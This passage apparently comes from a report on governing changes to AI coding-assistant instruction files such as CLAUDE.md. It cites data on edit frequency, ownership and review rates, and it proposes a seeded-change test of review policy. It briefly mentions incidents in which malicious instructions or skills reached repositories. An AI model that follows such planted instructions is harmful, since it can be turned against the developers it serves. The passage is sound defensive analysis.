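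The total review work looks manageable, but it comes in bursts. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found a median gap of about one day between commits to a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file, and about three days for Copilot's files. A developer who has just noticed a mistake in the instructions may not want to wait until the next day for an owner's approval.

Half of the changes in Sun and colleagues' data affected fewer than ten lines. A team still needs to review small edits, because they may change what the assistant is told to do. In a sample of 100 later commits, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues found that 92 added, changed or removed directives.

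Projects may have more trouble finding a second reviewer than finding time for review. Shanto and colleagues report that the most active contributor made, on average, between 88.5% and 96.2% of a file's recorded changes, depending on the format. That person is the obvious owner of the file but can't independently review their own edits. A project with one maintainer therefore has only the automated checks.

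### Will the owner read the change?

Critics of mandatory review can argue that owners will approve routine text without reading it, and Yang and colleagues' data support them. Of 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, only 792 (27.6%) received a comment that raised a real concern about those files. Bare approvals made up 18.9% of the human comments on the files. Review is probably less thorough overall, since the study covered only projects with more than 100 stars and pull requests with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

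However, the same data suggest that people who glance at the file and approve it are the smaller part of the problem:

| What happened | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody but the author reviewed anything | 721 | 25.1% |
| Reviewers commented, but not on the instruction file | 949 | 33.1% |
| Reviewers commented on the file without raising a concern | 408 | 14.2% |
| Reviewers raised at least one concern about the file | 792 | 27.6% |

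In more than half of the cases, no comment concerned the instruction file. One likely cause is that 69% of the pull requests also changed other files, usually code. Requiring a named owner's approval would direct someone to the file in these cases, but that person might approve the change without reading the file or commenting on it.

A team could require a separate approval for instruction changes within the same pull request as the code, so that reviewers don't overlook them. Shanto and colleagues found that 65.2% of CLAUDE.md updates came together with code changes, often because the file describes that code. Putting the instructions in a separate pull request would also make them easier to notice, but they may be wrong until both changes are merged.

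It also makes sense to send the owner only the changes that need close review, such as a wider scope, a new link, a new command or an unfamiliar package. New files need it too, because they have no earlier version to compare with. But 72.4% of the changed instruction files in Yang and colleagues' sample were new, so this rule would save owners little work while a company is still introducing coding assistants. It should help more once most projects have their files.

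None of these studies compares projects with and without a review policy, or counts how many attacks a policy stops. Yang and colleagues measured whether reviewers raised concerns, not whether review prevented harm. The case for review therefore relies on reasoning from incidents, which give it mixed support. A maintainer accepted AIR's test skill despite having a pull request to review, and an attacker changed Florescu's repositories without opening a pull request.

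A company could test a policy with fairly little effort. With the reviewers' general consent, it could slip harmless scope changes into internal pull requests in repositories with and without the policy. It would then count how many changes reached the main branch and measure how long the reviews took.
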